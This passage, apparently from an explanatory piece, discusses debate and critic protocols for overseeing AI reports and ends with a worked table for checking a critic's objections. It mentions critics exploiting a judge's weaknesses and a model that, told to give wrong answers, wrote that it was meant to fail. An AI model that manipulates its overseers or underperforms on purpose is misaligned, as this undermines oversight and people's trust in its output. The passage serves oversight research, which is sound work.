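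Someone who prefers to check the steps benefits differently, because an objection narrows a twelve-step report to one claim, which takes much less work to verify. The findings about rebuttals suggest that a coordinator who can check that claim needs one specific objection, not a long exchange.

The critic's arguments can be rhetoric just as the sender's can. Opposed interests give each side a reason to expose the other, but they don't make either side truthful, and a critic that gains by winning will exploit the judge's weaknesses if it can. The word limit kept the mathematics judge accurate by restricting rhetoric.

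These experiments are of little use to anyone who treats reasoning as a by-product of computation, because Kenton and colleagues let both players reason privately and showed the judge only the finished arguments. The private reasoning might have been the most revealing part, since it would expose a critic that found no error and then claimed a catastrophic one. Some of this reasoning did appear in the text meant for the judge. When the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, it sometimes wrote in its solution that it was supposed to get the answer wrong.

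For the time-zone report, the coordinator should ask the critic for one objection that the coordinator can look up, such as the number of an order that was placed at noon but has the wrong date. Suppose the coordinator tries this on 100 old reports, 60 of them correct, with a critic whose training has made it object readily.

| What happened | Right diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | Odds for the diagnosis | Apply the fix? |
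|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic raised no objection | 30 | 4 | 7.5:1 | Yes |
| It objected, but its claim turned out to be false | 27 | 3 | 9:1 | Yes |
| It objected, and its claim was true | 3 | 33 | 0.09:1 | No |

If the coordinator rejects every diagnosis the critic attacks, it applies 30 right fixes and 4 wrong ones. A wrong fix does four times as much harm as a right one does good, so the net gain equals 14 right fixes. If the coordinator looks up each claim first, it applies 57 right fixes and 7 wrong ones, and the net gain rises to 29. Looking up the claims would change fewer decisions if the critic objected only when it had found something.
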